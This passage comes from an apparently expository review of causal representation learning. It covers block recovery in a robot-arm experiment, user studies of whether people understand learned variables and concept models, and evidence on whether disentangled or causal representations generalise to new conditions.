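Acartürk and colleagues call their CRL method's result comparable to that of RoboPEPP trained on 5 percent of the labels, or about 6,500 poses. That is a little generous, since RoboPEPP was clearly better on joints 3 and 5. The CRL method also used 1,000 labelled poses after training, to convert each learned variable into an angle. It was more accurate on every joint than RoboPEPP trained on a similar number of labels (1 percent, or about 1,300 poses). RoboPEPP trained on all the labels was far more accurate than CRL.

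The harder experiment used videos from six environments, with 4,000 short movements in each. In each environment, one joint was meant to turn by at least 0.5 radians (29 degrees) while the others moved by less than 0.05. Successive frames were strongly correlated and there was no undisturbed environment, so the researchers compared the first half of each movement with the second half. They describe this comparison as a stand-in for the quantity in the theorem.

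They gave the network between 8 and 32 learned variables and designated six of them as the block. They then measured how well a nonlinear formula could predict the joint angles from those six, and from all the learned variables together:

| Learned variables | Weight of the block penalty | R² from the six in the block | R² from all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| 16 | 50 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
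| 16 | 100 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| 32 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| 32 | 50 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 32 | 100 | 0.55 | 0.66 |

The penalty moved most of the available information into the block, but some information was lost overall. The first compression had already limited how much the block could hold, since R² from its output was 0.77. With a penalty weight of 50, the block's score stayed between 0.58 and 0.63 whether the network had 8, 12, 16 or 32 variables. The score also hardly changed when each environment moved two joints instead of one.

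The network trained without a penalty is a weak baseline, because nothing in its training encourages it to favour the six designated variables. An ordinary autoencoder with only six variables would have had to put all its information in those six, but the researchers did not test one. All the results come from a single random start, so small differences between rows mean little.

The experiment also doesn't test whether the block excludes other latent variables, which is the separation that makes the theorem useful. All six joints were in the active block, and the lighting, background and cameras stayed fixed, so there were no other latent variables to exclude. When the block includes every latent variable and the network has exactly that many learned variables, perfect reconstruction alone guarantees block recovery. The surplus variables gave the researchers something to measure, but they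 also violate the theorem's assumptions. A stronger test would also move the lamp or the camera and check that this doesn't affect the block. Acartürk and colleagues acknowledge that they used only simulations and that the field needs to start working with real data.

### What a mixed block is good for

The robot's network has no separate number for the elbow. Changing one of its six numbers might bend the shoulder, elbow and wrist together, and the theorem would still hold. The scores in the video experiment come from a formula fitted to 1,000 labelled poses, so reading even a single joint requires labels. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern on CausalVerse, where a contrastive method designed for block recovery had an average R² of 0.97 but an MCC of 0.43.

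A mixed block can still be useful for statistical adjustment. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a heavier tool slows the arm down, and operators tend to attach the heavy tool when the arm is in certain poses. The pose then affects both the choice of tool and the speed, so the engineer should compare movements that start from the same pose. Fixing all six mixed numbers also fixes all six joint angles, so adjusting for the numbers works as well as adjusting for the angles. Yao and colleagues note more generally that variables used for adjustment may stay mixed if the mixture is invertible.

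The engineer cannot use the same block to work out how bending the elbow by ten degrees affects the speed. Separating the joints would not be enough, because elementwise recovery leaves the scale of each variable unknown. Yao and colleagues note that if the cause or the outcome is latent, estimating an average effect requires a direct measurement or other additional information. Adjusting for the pose also requires a block that contains all of it. The learned block, with an R² of about 0.6, misses part of the pose, so some of the tool's apparent effect could still come from the pose.

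## Studies of whether people understand the learned variables

People control a network more easily when each of its variables tracks one property of the data. The best evidence comes from a 2021 experiment with simple images and curves. The networks in that experiment had no causal graph, and no later user study appears to have tested whether adding one helps.

### Matching a target with sliders

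In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) showed participants two pictures generated by the same network from different values of its learned variables. Participants moved a slider for each variable until the first picture matched the second, and saw the picture and an agreement score change as they did so. Ross and colleagues expected people to do this faster and more reliably if they understood what each slider did.

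They used two artificial data sets, each with five true variables. dSprites consists of small black-and-white images of a single shape, which varies in type, size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position. Sinelines, which they created for the study, consists of curves with 64 points. Each curve is the sum of a straight line and a wave:

x_t = z₁·t + z₂ + z₃·sin(z₄·t + z₅)

The variables z₁ and z₂ are the slope and height of the line, and the other three are the amplitude, frequency and phase of the wave.

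A match required 90 percent agreement. On dSprites, an otherwise correct square 20 pixels wide could be at most 2 pixels too far to one side. On Sinelines, 90 percent of the points had to lie within 0.5 of the target. Participants could skip a target after trying for 30 seconds.

Each of the three models had five sliders. The ground-truth model's sliders controlled the true variables. For Sinelines this model was the formula above, and for dSprites it was a decoder trained on the true values. The plain autoencoder was trained only to reproduce its input, so nothing discouraged it from mixing the variables. The variational autoencoder (VAE) was also trained to reproduce its input, but its training added noise to the learned variables and penalised departures from independent normal distributions. VAEs have a reputation for keeping variables separate, although their training doesn't guarantee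 it.

For each data set, Ross and colleagues recruited 15 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person used all three models in random order, with five targets per model. Participants had to solve the practice questions before continuing, and the researchers kept the results of everyone who finished. The table gives the average share of targets matched, the reported difficulty on a scale from 1 to 7, and the DCI disentanglement score.

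| Data set | Model | DCI | Targets matched | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Ground truth | 1.00 | 0.75 | 4.2 |
| dSprites | VAE | 0.40 | 0.51 | 6.2 |
| dSprites | Plain autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.15 | 6.9 |
| Sinelines | Ground truth | 1.00 | 0.83 | 4.0 |
| Sinelines | VAE | 0.40 | 0.63 | 4.1 |
| Sinelines | Plain autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.34 | 5.9 |

On dSprites, participants matched nearly four out of five targets with the true variables, but fewer than one in five with the plain autoencoder. The difference between these two models was significant on both data sets, even after a strict correction for the study's 435 statistical tests. The VAE scored between them, but this ranking is less certain because its differences from the other two models were not significant after the correction. Participants missed about a fifth of the targets even with the true variables, so the scores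 partly reflect the time limit and the precision required.

The two VAEs had the same DCI score, but participants found the dSprites VAE almost as hard as the plain autoencoder and the Sinelines VAE about as easy as the true variables. Comments from a pilot study, in which three people talked through the task, suggest why. The user of the Sinelines VAE quickly found one slider for the slope and another for the height, and had trouble only with the wave. The user of the dSprites VAE noticed that two sliders were "moving the object in the diagonal way". This resembles the block-recovery example with the controls x + y and x − y, except that here the relationship was also curved. The user found it confusing and resorted to trial and error. Straight diagonal controls might have been easier to learn, but the study did not test this.

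### Handwritten digits and ten variables

Ross and colleagues then used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits that has no list of true variables. They added three models. The β-TCVAE is a VAE with an extra penalty on statistical dependence between its variables. A semi-supervised version also received the digit's label during training, so users could select the digit with a row of buttons and adjust its style with the sliders. InfoGAN learns to generate images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones, while keeping some of its input variables recoverable from the image.

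This time each participant used only one model and had seven targets. The final sample had 15 participants per model. A match required 75 percent agreement.

| Model | Targets matched, five sliders | Targets matched, ten sliders | Difficulty, five sliders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-supervised β-TCVAE | 0.73 | 0.71 | 3.4 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.62 | not tested | 5.0 |
| InfoGAN | 0.51 | not tested | 5.7 |
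| VAE | 0.40 | not tested | 5.9 |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.38 | 0.35 | 5.6 |

The averages hardly changed when the number of sliders rose from five to ten. But the median fell from three matches out of seven to one with the plain autoencoder, and rose from five to six with the semi-supervised model.

Excluding some participants made the plain autoencoder look better than it was. Ross and colleagues dropped everyone who matched no targets, partly because some had not noticed the digit buttons and partly because others had given up. They kept 88 percent of participants for the semi-supervised model with ten sliders, but only 42 percent for the plain autoencoder with ten. If we assume that everyone they dropped had matched nothing, the averages become about 0.62 and 0.15, which is a wider gap than the published one.

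The good result with ten sliders doesn't show that people can keep track of ten meaningful variables, because training had left several of the semi-supervised model's variables with little effect on the image. In a separate study, ten students talked through the task, five of them with the ten-variable models, and they gave those variables labels such as "nothing" and "ignore". Even so, students' agreement that they understood many of the variables was lower with ten variables, falling from 3.6 to 2.4 on a scale from 1 to 5.

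The students agreed more about what the semi-supervised model's variables did than about the β-TCVAE's. With five sliders, several people independently described the same variable of the semi-supervised model as rotation or skew. For one β-TCVAE variable, people wrote "thickness", "closedness", "0-1" and "2-0", which suggests that the slider changed both the style of the digit and the digit itself. None of the ten students found the plain autoencoder comprehensible, and all of them found the semi-supervised model easier to understand, largely because they could choose the digit directly. Part of the semi-supervised model's advantage therefore comes from the human labels used in training, not from disentanglement the network learned on its own.

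People could score well on the slider task without understanding the sliders. Users who could not make sense of a model often moved one slider at a time and watched for the agreement score to rise. This might work more often with a model that can draw fewer different images, because there are fewer possibilities to search. Ross and colleagues found that differences in range did not explain all the results. The semi-supervised model reproduced digits more accurately than the β-TCVAE, so it could draw a wider range, yet people did better with it. The ground-truth model for Sinelines could draw every curve exactly and still had the best results. Users also tended to improve from the first targets to the last with the clearer models, which suggests that they were learning what the sliders meant.

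### Why guessing one variable at a time failed

Ross and colleagues compared the slider task with a more conventional test. Participants saw a picture and had to say whether one hidden variable was low, medium or high. To help them, the screen showed either groups of example pictures for each level or rows of pictures in which only that variable changed. Random guessing would give a score of 0.33. With groups of examples, the average scores were:

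| Model | dSprites | Sinelines |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| VAE | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.61 | 0.81 |

On Sinelines, the plain autoencoder did best, although its variables were the most mixed. None of the differences between models in this test met the study's threshold for significance.

The main problem was that people could answer without understanding the variable. They looked for the group of examples that most resembled the picture. One user called this "blind trust" in visual matching. For some of the autoencoder's variables, the examples within a level were so alike that the right group was obvious.

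The true variables also made some questions nearly impossible to answer. Rotation and phase run in a circle, so "low" values near 0 and "high" values near a full turn give almost the same picture. When a wave has almost no amplitude, changing its frequency has no visible effect. A variable can therefore be easy to explain but hard to read from a single picture. The slider task avoids most of these problems because users see the effect of each change immediately and can adjust several variables together. It also accepts any setting that gives the right picture, including a full turn in place of no turn.

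Research papers often present learned variables as rows of images in which one variable changes, and the conventional test resembles this format. The results are a reason to be cautious about such figures, since readers may recognise a visual pattern without being able to predict how changing the variable will affect other pictures.

### What the slider study leaves open

All the data were simple, and the researchers had built the best model on dSprites and Sinelines from the true variables. The study shows that people benefit from clean variables, but not that CRL can supply them. Most of the students complained that the agreement score for digits did not match their own sense of similarity. More complex data would need a better measure, and a network with dozens of variables might overwhelm users.

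None of the models had causal arrows between its variables, so a user never had to work out that changing one property would change another. The results therefore give no evidence about causal graphs. They do support disentanglement, and they fit Marconato and colleagues' definition of alignment, which forbids mixing.

The slider task would need changes before it could test such graphs. Suppose a network has learned the dimmer lamp, including the arrow from angle to brightness. A participant who matches the brightness and then tilts the lamp will have to correct the brightness again. Without the arrow, the two sliders work separately and the match is easier, so a network that lacks it could score better even though it makes wrong predictions about the real lamp. A fairer test would give two groups the same variables, one with the arrow and one without, and ask them to predict what the lamp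 will do after an intervention.

### An automatic score for recommendation models

A more recent study seems to support the link between disentanglement and interpretability, but it had no human participants. In *Are Representation Disentanglement and Interpretability Linked in Recommendation Models?*, Dervishaj, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025) examined five models that learn users' tastes from their past choices, training each on four data sets covering films, children's books, music and local businesses.

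The true causes of people's tastes are unknown, so the researchers built substitutes from item descriptions. For example, they sorted popular film tags into 20 clusters and assigned a user to a cluster if at least half of the films the user had rated belonged to it. They trained a classifier for each cluster to predict from the learned variables whether a user belonged to it, and used these classifiers to compute the DCI disentanglement score.

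The interpretability score came from the same classifiers. Two standard explanation methods, LIME and SHAP, estimated how much each classifier relied on each learned variable. The score is high if different classifiers rely on different variables, and zero if they all rely on the same ones in the same proportions.

Disentanglement and interpretability had correlations between 0.51 and 0.95. A strong correlation is hardly surprising, because the two scores measure nearly the same thing. Take two clusters and two learned variables, and suppose that the first classifier relies 90 percent on the first variable and 10 percent on the second, while the other classifier does the reverse. As in the earlier DCI example, this split gives a disentanglement score of 0.53. The interpretability score uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares the entropy H (in bits) of the two classifiers' average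 profile with the average of their entropies:

H(0.5, 0.5) − H(0.9, 0.1) = 1 − 0.47 = 0.53

In this example the two scores are identical if both methods assign the same importance to each variable. In practice the methods differ somewhat and there are more clusters, so the scores aren't perfectly correlated. But neither score measures whether a person could say what a variable means. A variable that predicts one cluster of film tags might still make no sense to the people whose tastes it describes.

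The result for accuracy is more informative, because the researchers measured accuracy separately, by checking whether items that users had chosen appeared near the top of the recommendations. Accuracy had no consistent relationship with disentanglement. On the Yelp data, a simple matrix method called PureSVD had the highest disentanglement score (0.30) but an accuracy of only 0.030. MacridVAE, a model designed to separate users' intentions, had a lower disentanglement score (0.22) and more than twice the accuracy (0.065). MacridVAE was the most accurate model on all four data sets, including the film data, where it had the lowest disentanglement score of the five models. The results therefore support neither the common claim that disentanglement improves recommendations nor the worry that it makes them worse.

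Even the disentanglement scores are uncertain. Dervishaj and colleagues tried to reproduce the scores in an earlier paper and got values up to 78 percent lower. The difference may come from how each team constructed its substitute for the true variables.

### Concept models with a causal graph

Some recent networks combine a causal graph with variables that already have names. They build on the concept bottleneck model, which first predicts concepts such as "striped chest" from an image and then uses only those concepts to classify the image, for example by species of bird. Users can correct a wrong concept and see whether the classification changes. Unlike most CRL methods, these models usually learn their concepts from labeled examples, so users don't have to discover what each variable means.

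An ordinary concept bottleneck model treats every concept as a direct cause of the label. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts lung cancer from "smoker" and "cough", which might lead a reader to conclude that reducing the cough would reduce the risk of cancer. The paper's own model arranges the concepts in a graph, which is estimated from data and then refined by a language model that consults background documents. *Causal Concept Graph Models* (Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) presents models that learn a graph among the concepts during training.

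De Felice and colleagues describe their model as more interpretable, and Dominici and colleagues call a model causally transparent if its users can answer what-if questions about it. But the main experiments in both papers are automatic and don't involve human participants. On simulated data from a medical monitoring system whose true graph has 46 arrows, De Felice and colleagues' graph had 10 wrong arrows, compared with 78 for the structure of an ordinary concept model. Dominici and colleagues corrected a model's wrong concept predictions for photographs of celebrities. After seven corrections, accuracy on the remaining concepts and labels had risen by about 15 percentage points.

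These experiments show that the graphs affect the networks' predictions in useful ways. No user study of either model, or of any other network with a causal graph, appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026.

Such a study would have to distinguish understanding the network from understanding the world. Dominici and colleagues emphasise that their graph describes how the network makes its predictions, which need not match real causes. For the celebrity photographs, the network uses "attractive" to predict "wearing lipstick". A user could learn this rule and use it to predict the network's output, but would be wrong to conclude that being attractive causes people to wear lipstick.

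The paper's own examples show how hard the arrows can be to follow. When the researchers switch on "wearing lipstick", the network also switches on "attractive". In the published graph, attractiveness is a cause of wearing lipstick, so it should not change when lipstick is switched on. The example therefore conflicts with the graph if both come from the same network.

### How people use named concepts

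The largest recent study of concept models suggests that automatic corrections give too favourable a picture. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 705 participants in total. One group classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and another sorted photographs of sparrows into two species. The models used six named concepts and had no causal graph.

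Each person classified ten items. Some worked alone, while others saw the model's label, the label with its concepts, or the label with concepts they could change. The model was right on eight of the ten items. Average accuracy was:

| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

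People did better with concepts than with no support, but the differences between the three kinds of support were not significant. About a third of the people who could edit the concepts never did. When Bogani and colleagues left them out, accuracy on sparrows with editable concepts rose to 86 percent, barely significantly better than with the label alone (p = 0.049). The people who edited may simply have been more motivated, although leaving out the others made no difference for emails.

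Participants also missed most of the model's mistakes. They changed only 22 percent of the wrongly detected concepts in emails and 33 percent in sparrows, and they also changed 9 and 5 percent of the correct ones. By contrast, the automatic tests of causal concept models always put in the right value. A causal graph might make each human correction more useful by passing it on to related concepts, but it would pass on wrong corrections as well. The gain of 15 percentage points is therefore weak evidence of how much real users would gain.

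*Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) reports a user study in which 72 people each answered 18 questions about concepts that a network had learned without labels. They picked out the image that did not belong to a concept, chose another image that did, and named the concept in one or two words. These questions test whether people recognise a concept, not whether they can predict what changing it will do.

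People may need help even with a correct causal graph. In *From the Task Boundaries of Narrative Text to Structural Anchoring, Uncertainty Triggers*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) studied how people use causal graphs alongside direct explanations and stories that convey the same facts. In one study, 24 participants worked with three causal models and could switch freely between the three formats. Deng and colleagues describe people using the graph to establish the structure, turning to an explanation when they are unsure, and checking the formats against each other. The graphs were teaching examples that the researchers had reviewed, so participants did not face the wrong arrows and mixed variables that a trained network might contain.

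## Generalisation to new conditions: the causal argument and image experiments

Representing each cause with its own variable can help a network under new conditions, but only if the rest of the network can also handle the change. In image experiments, decoders have failed on new combinations of familiar values even when given perfectly separated variables. A causal method from October 2026 did better than ordinary training on several image benchmarks, though the researchers tuned it on the test conditions.

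### Why independent mechanisms should help

The causal argument splits the joint distribution of the causal variables S₁ to S_n into one factor per mechanism:

p(S₁, …, S_n) = ∏ p(S_i | PA_i)

where PA_i are again the direct causes of S_i. If a change of conditions alters only a few mechanisms, as Schölkopf and colleagues assumed, a network can reuse the other factors.

In the dimmer lamp example, B := −0.5·A + noise, where the angle A and the noise both have variance 1. Weakening the dimmer, so that −0.5 becomes −0.2, changes p(B | A) but not p(A). In the reverse split, p(B) · p(A | B), both factors change, because the variance of the brightness B falls from 1.25 to 1.04 and the best prediction of the angle changes from −0.4·B to −0.19·B. A network built on the causal split would have to relearn one rule and could keep its encoder and decoder.

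*Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026) sums up the hope behind CRL that a representation which captures each change separately will give its users interpretability, robustness and generalisation "for free". But having the right variables does not guarantee generalisation to new conditions. Suppose a knob on the lamp raises the average brightness by f(a) at setting a, and the training data contain increases of 0, 10 and 20 at settings 0, 1 and 2. Two models can both fit these data and have the correct brightness variable, yet predict different pictures at setting 3 because one has f(3) = 30 and the other has f(3) = 50.

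Yi and colleagues therefore treat identifiability and extrapolation as separate problems. They describe each condition a by

log p(c | a) − log p(c | a₀)

which compares the density of the latent variables c with their density under a reference condition a₀. Two models that agree on the observed conditions also agree on a new one exactly when the relation between their log ratios extends to it. For the knob, assuming that f is a straight line would be enough, but someone has to make that assumption.

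### Cows, camels and their backgrounds

Suppose a network learns to tell cows from camels, with equal numbers of each. In the training photographs, 90 percent of the cows stand on grass and 90 percent of the camels on sand. Some animals are partly hidden, so shape alone gives the right answer 85 percent of the time. Within each species, errors from shape are independent of errors from background.

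When the clues disagree, the background favours its animal by 0.9/0.1, or 9 to 1, and the shape favours the other by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7 to 1. The most accurate classifier for these photographs follows the background every time. Ordinary training, which minimises the average error on the training data, pushes a network towards this solution. Its accuracy then depends on where the animals stand:

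| Animals on their usual background | Background classifier | Shape classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (training) | 90% | 85% |
| 85% | 85% | 85% |
| 50% | 50% | 85% |
| 10% | 10% | 85% |

The shape classifier stays accurate because a camel has the same shape everywhere. The change affected a separate mechanism, the link between animal and place. But the classifier that uses place, the unstable clue, is still more accurate unless the share falls below 85 percent.

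### New combinations, new values and changed correlations

"New conditions" can mean several things, which make different demands on a network. For the lamp, they might be:

| Change | Training photographs | Test photographs |
|---|---|---|
| New combination | The lamp is bright or steeply tilted, never both | It is both |
| New value | The angle is between 10 and 40 degrees | The angle is 60 degrees |
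| Changed correlation | Steeply tilted lamps are usually dim | Steeply tilted lamps are usually bright |

*Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) calls a combination of feature values x and y new if each value occurs but the two never occur together, so that p(X = x) > 0 and p(Y = y) > 0, but p(X = x, Y = y) = 0. It argues that a truly disentangled representation should have no difficulty with such combinations, because each value is familiar and the network can extract each feature separately.

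This argument does not cover values absent from the training data. An encoder trained without any images at an angle of 60 degrees may output the wrong angle for one, however well it separates angle from brightness. When a correlation changes, as in the photographs of cows and camels, the classifier may still rely on the wrong variable even if all the learned variables are correct.

### Early tests on images and tables

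In an encouraging early test, *Structured Disentangled Representations* (2018) removed some combinations from a set of handwritten digits, such as thick sevens or narrow zeros, and retrained its model. The model could still reconstruct the missing kinds of digit. Larger comparisons later found no general benefit. *Vector-based Representation is the Key* (2023) describes two of these studies. Montero and colleagues (2021) tested hand-picked combinations, and Xu and colleagues (2022) tested random ones. In both, VAEs with better disentanglement did no better on new combinations, and sometimes did worse.

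Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings*, identified where a benefit does appear. They rendered a million images of a simulated robot finger next to a cube, varying seven properties: the finger's three joint angles and the cube's colour, rotation and position along two axes. They trained 1,080 VAEs, half of them on pairs of images that differed in a single property. Only models in this half reached high disentanglement, and 29 percent of the half had a DCI score above 0.99.

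The researchers then trained small predictors to read the properties from the learned variables, and tested them on cubes of other colours. In the tests where the encoder had already seen these colours and only the predictor had not, better disentanglement was associated with smaller errors in the other six properties. Suppose a network stores the joint angle plus half the hue in one number. A predictor trained only on red cubes cannot learn to subtract the hue, so it misjudges the angle when the cube is blue. The relationship between disentanglement and error was strong for predictors made of decision trees, which split on one variable at a time, and mild for neural networks, which can undo some mixing themselves.

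The relationship was weaker when the colours were also new to the encoder, and minor at best on 1,809 photographs of the real robot. Adding noise to the training images helped in both cases, but made no difference when the encoder had already seen the colours. The best-separated models also drew the fingertip passing through the cube or the floor, so a network can produce new combinations that the real system doesn't allow.

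In tabular data, the causes are often measured directly, so researchers can test the causal argument without learning any variables. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, chose 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with data from several domains. For each task, they selected the features that influence the outcome, trained models on these alone, and compared them with models trained on every available feature.

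Nastl and Hardt found that models using all the features were more accurate than models using only the causal ones in every task, both in the original domain and in new ones. The causal models also lost at least as much accuracy when the domain changed. Causal learning methods did no better than standard models trained on the causal features.

*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) replies that several of the supposedly causal features changed their relationship with the outcome between domains, while some non-causal features were stable. It argues that the study therefore shows that the causal argument's assumptions did not hold, not that the argument is wrong. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it offers little to practitioners, who would need to know in advance which relationships will remain stable. The study's results also fit the cows and camels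 example, where an unstable clue is worth using until its link to the animal weakens enough.

### A decoder that mixes separated variables

The early image studies made it hard to tell whether failures came from the encoder or the decoder. Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, left out the encoder and gave a decoder perfectly separated variables. The decoder had to draw a blurred spot at position (x, y) in a small picture, typically 28 pixels wide. Training covered every position except those in a central square, so it included every value of x and every value of y, but never a middle x with a middle y.

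The researchers tried several ways of supplying the position, for instance 28 numbers for x and another 28 for y, or a single number for each. The decoders failed in most of the central square with all of them. Instead of one spot they drew several, at places where the training pictures had the right x or the right y. The output was approximately

D(x, y) ≈ D(x, ȳ) + D(x̄, y)

where D is the decoder and a bar marks the average of the training inputs for that coordinate. In other words, the decoder overlaid remembered pictures that shared one coordinate with the target.

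To see where the separation broke down, Liang and colleagues measured how each layer's activity changed when x or y changed slightly. If J_x and J_y are the lists of these changes, their score is

1 − |J_x · J_y| / (|J_x|² + |J_y|²)

The score is 1 when the two changes are perpendicular and 0.5, its lowest value, when they are identical. It fell from layer to layer, which indicates that the decoder gradually mixed inputs it had received separately. The researchers attribute the mixing to the hole in the training data. The inputs fill a complete square but the training pictures do not, so a network that fits one to the other has to distort the space between them.

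One remedy changes the network. Each value of x and each value of y first becomes a picture-like grid of numbers, of the form

W_ij = Σ_n λ_n · v_i^(n) · u_j^(n)

for row i and column j. One penalty favours grids that need few terms, and another favours patterns v and u that vary little. A vertical stripe is an ideal grid, because its value depends only on the column and one term is enough. With both penalties, the decoder did best on held-out positions. Without them it had the lowest error on familiar positions and the highest on new ones, so a test on familiar positions would have favoured the wrong network.

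The other remedy is to add images of stripes to the training data, a vertical one for each x and a horizontal one for each y, with the other coordinate marked as missing. A decoder trained only on stripes drew two crossing stripes at positions it had never seen. After it had also seen some spots from outside the excluded region, it drew a proper spot at the crossing. Without stripes, the number of spots needed for 90 percent accuracy grew roughly as N³ for images N pixels wide, but with stripes the total number of training images grew only in proportion to N. For images 28 pixels wide, that means 56 stripes and roughly 200 spots.

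Stripes work because a picture can show a horizontal position without a vertical one. A photograph cannot show a lamp's brightness without also showing some angle, so stripes have no obvious equivalent there. Brightness and angle also interact, since the same change of angle alters the pixel values more when the lamp is bright. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) identifies interacting factors like these as the hard case, and describes the relationship between disentanglement and generalisation to new combinations as still unclear. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested their remedies on large models or natural images.

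Another experiment used rotated pictures of the digit 4 and left angles between 160 and 200 degrees out of training. For the missing angles, the network blended the pictures from either end of the gap. Angle was the only variable, so better separation of variables could not have helped the network with these new values.

### More varied data without a causal model

Ordinary training can also improve if the data vary more. In *Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization* (del Río, Florea and colleagues, 2025), a network received images of three to ten simple objects and had to fill in a missing property in a written description. Cubes and cylinders appeared only in certain colours during training and in the remaining colours in the test.

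With eight colours, the network's accuracy on shape fell by 99 percentage points from familiar to new combinations. This left it well below the 33 percent expected from guessing among three shapes, so the network had probably learned to infer shape from colour. The test therefore involved a misleading correlation as well as new combinations, like showing a camel on grass to a network that had seen camels only on sand. More training images of the same kind made the result slightly worse.

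Raising the number of colours from eight to 216 improved accuracy on new combinations by as much as 89 points. With 216 colours, training on only a quarter of the images still gave far better results than training on the full set with eight. Memorising every pairing of shape and colour is harder than learning the two separately when there are so many colours. Random changes of hue during training, which resemble an intervention on colour, raised accuracy by up to 15 points. del Río and colleagues found that more varied data also made the network's internal representation more disentangled, although they had not built this separation in.

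### The geometry that a linear classifier needs

Drawing a picture is harder than naming what is in it. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, studied encoders whose output, called an embedding, goes to one linear classifier per concept. They imposed three requirements:

- Some embedding must exist for every combination of concepts.
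- Classifiers trained on any permitted subset of combinations must be right on all of them.
- Retraining on another permitted subset must not change the predicted probabilities.

For k concepts with two values each, the permitted subsets may be all those with just over half of the combinations. Alternatively, each may consist of one combination plus the k others that differ from it in one concept. If training uses gradient descent on the usual logistic loss, the requirements imply that the embedding z of a combination c is a sum with one part per concept:

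z_c = u_1,c(1) + … + u_k,c(k)

The shift caused by changing one concept must also be perpendicular to the shift caused by changing any other. The proof uses the fact that when a linear classifier can separate the data, this kind of training approaches the boundary with the widest margin.

The animals show why sums alone are not enough. Take three training photographs and two possible encoders, each with a two-number embedding:

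| Photograph | Used in training | Perpendicular shifts | Slanted shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camel on grass | Yes | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Cow on grass | Yes | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Camel on sand | Yes | (2, 1) | (3.5, 1) |
| Cow on sand | No | (0, 1) | (1.5, 1) |

In both cases the cow on grass and the camel on grass are the closest pair of different animals, so the boundary with the widest margin lies halfway between them, where the first number is 1. The first encoder places the unseen cow on the correct side. The second places it on the camel side, because changing grass to sand also moves the embedding in the direction the classifier uses to recognise camels.

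Uselis and colleagues also prove that, for concepts with two values, sums with perpendicular shifts are sufficient. An encoder with elementwise recovery meets both conditions, since each concept has its own axis. But elementwise recovery isn't necessary, because rotating all the embeddings together leaves sums and right angles intact. A linear classifier can therefore handle new combinations even when no single number in the embedding matches a concept. The embedding needs at least k dimensions, however many values each concept has.

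The researchers then measured this geometry in the CLIP and SigLIP families, which learn to match images with captions, and in DINO, which learns from images alone. They estimated each part u by averaging the embeddings of all images that shared a value, such as all squares. Sums of these parts explained about 0.4 to 0.6 of the variation relevant to the concepts, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. Shifts for different concepts had an average cosine similarity of 0.09 to 0.12, where 0 means perpendicular, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network.

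The researchers trained linear classifiers on 10 percent of all combinations and measured accuracy on others. On all three data sets, models whose embeddings were closer to a sum were more accurate. The same was true when text descriptions replaced the trained classifiers. But the experiments compared existing models, and better models may simply score higher on both geometry and accuracy, so the results don't show that improving one model's geometry would improve its accuracy.

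"Requires" in the paper's title applies to the strict kind of generalisation set out in its three requirements. A model trained on one particular subset could succeed without meeting them all. The result also does not carry over to decoders. Liang and colleagues gave a decoder x and y as separate sets of numbers, so its input was already a sum with perpendicular shifts, but it still failed.

### A causal penalty compared with ordinary training

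The cows and camels call for a method that finds out which clues are stable. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, propose one called SaCRL. It doesn't try to recover every latent variable. Instead it compares environments, such as photographs and sketches, and looks for learned variables that satisfy one of three conditions:

| Assumed causal structure | Condition on the learned variables |
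|---|---|
| The label produces the image | Among images with the same label, they do not depend on the environment |
| Features of the image produce the label | Once they are known, the label does not depend on the environment |
| A hidden cause affects both the label and other features | They do not depend on the environment at all |

The condition for labels that produce images would exclude the background, because the share of cows on grass differs between places. Earlier methods enforce one fixed condition, which can remove useful information if the causal structure is different. SaCRL measures the violation V_k of each condition and gives it the weight

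α_k = exp(−β·V_k) / Σ_j exp(−β·V_j)

With β = 50 and violations of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.10, the weights are 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02. Training therefore focuses on the condition that the data come closest to satisfying, and it also reduces the prediction error in the worst environments.

Behnam and Wang first trained networks to tell coloured digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The colour matched the label in 90 percent of the images in one training environment and 80 percent in the other, but in only 10 percent of the test images. They also used three benchmarks of photographs and drawings, each time training on three domains and testing on a fourth. The networks for these benchmarks used fixed image features from earlier training, except in the last row of the table. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

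| Test | Ordinary training | SaCRL |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 27.2 | 45.2 |
| PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons, sketches) | 62.2 | 64.3 |
| VLCS (four collections of photographs) | 74.3 | 78.7 |
| OfficeHome (art, clip art, product images, photographs) | 56.5 | 59.6 |
| PACS photographs, whole network retrained | 95.1 | 95.0 |

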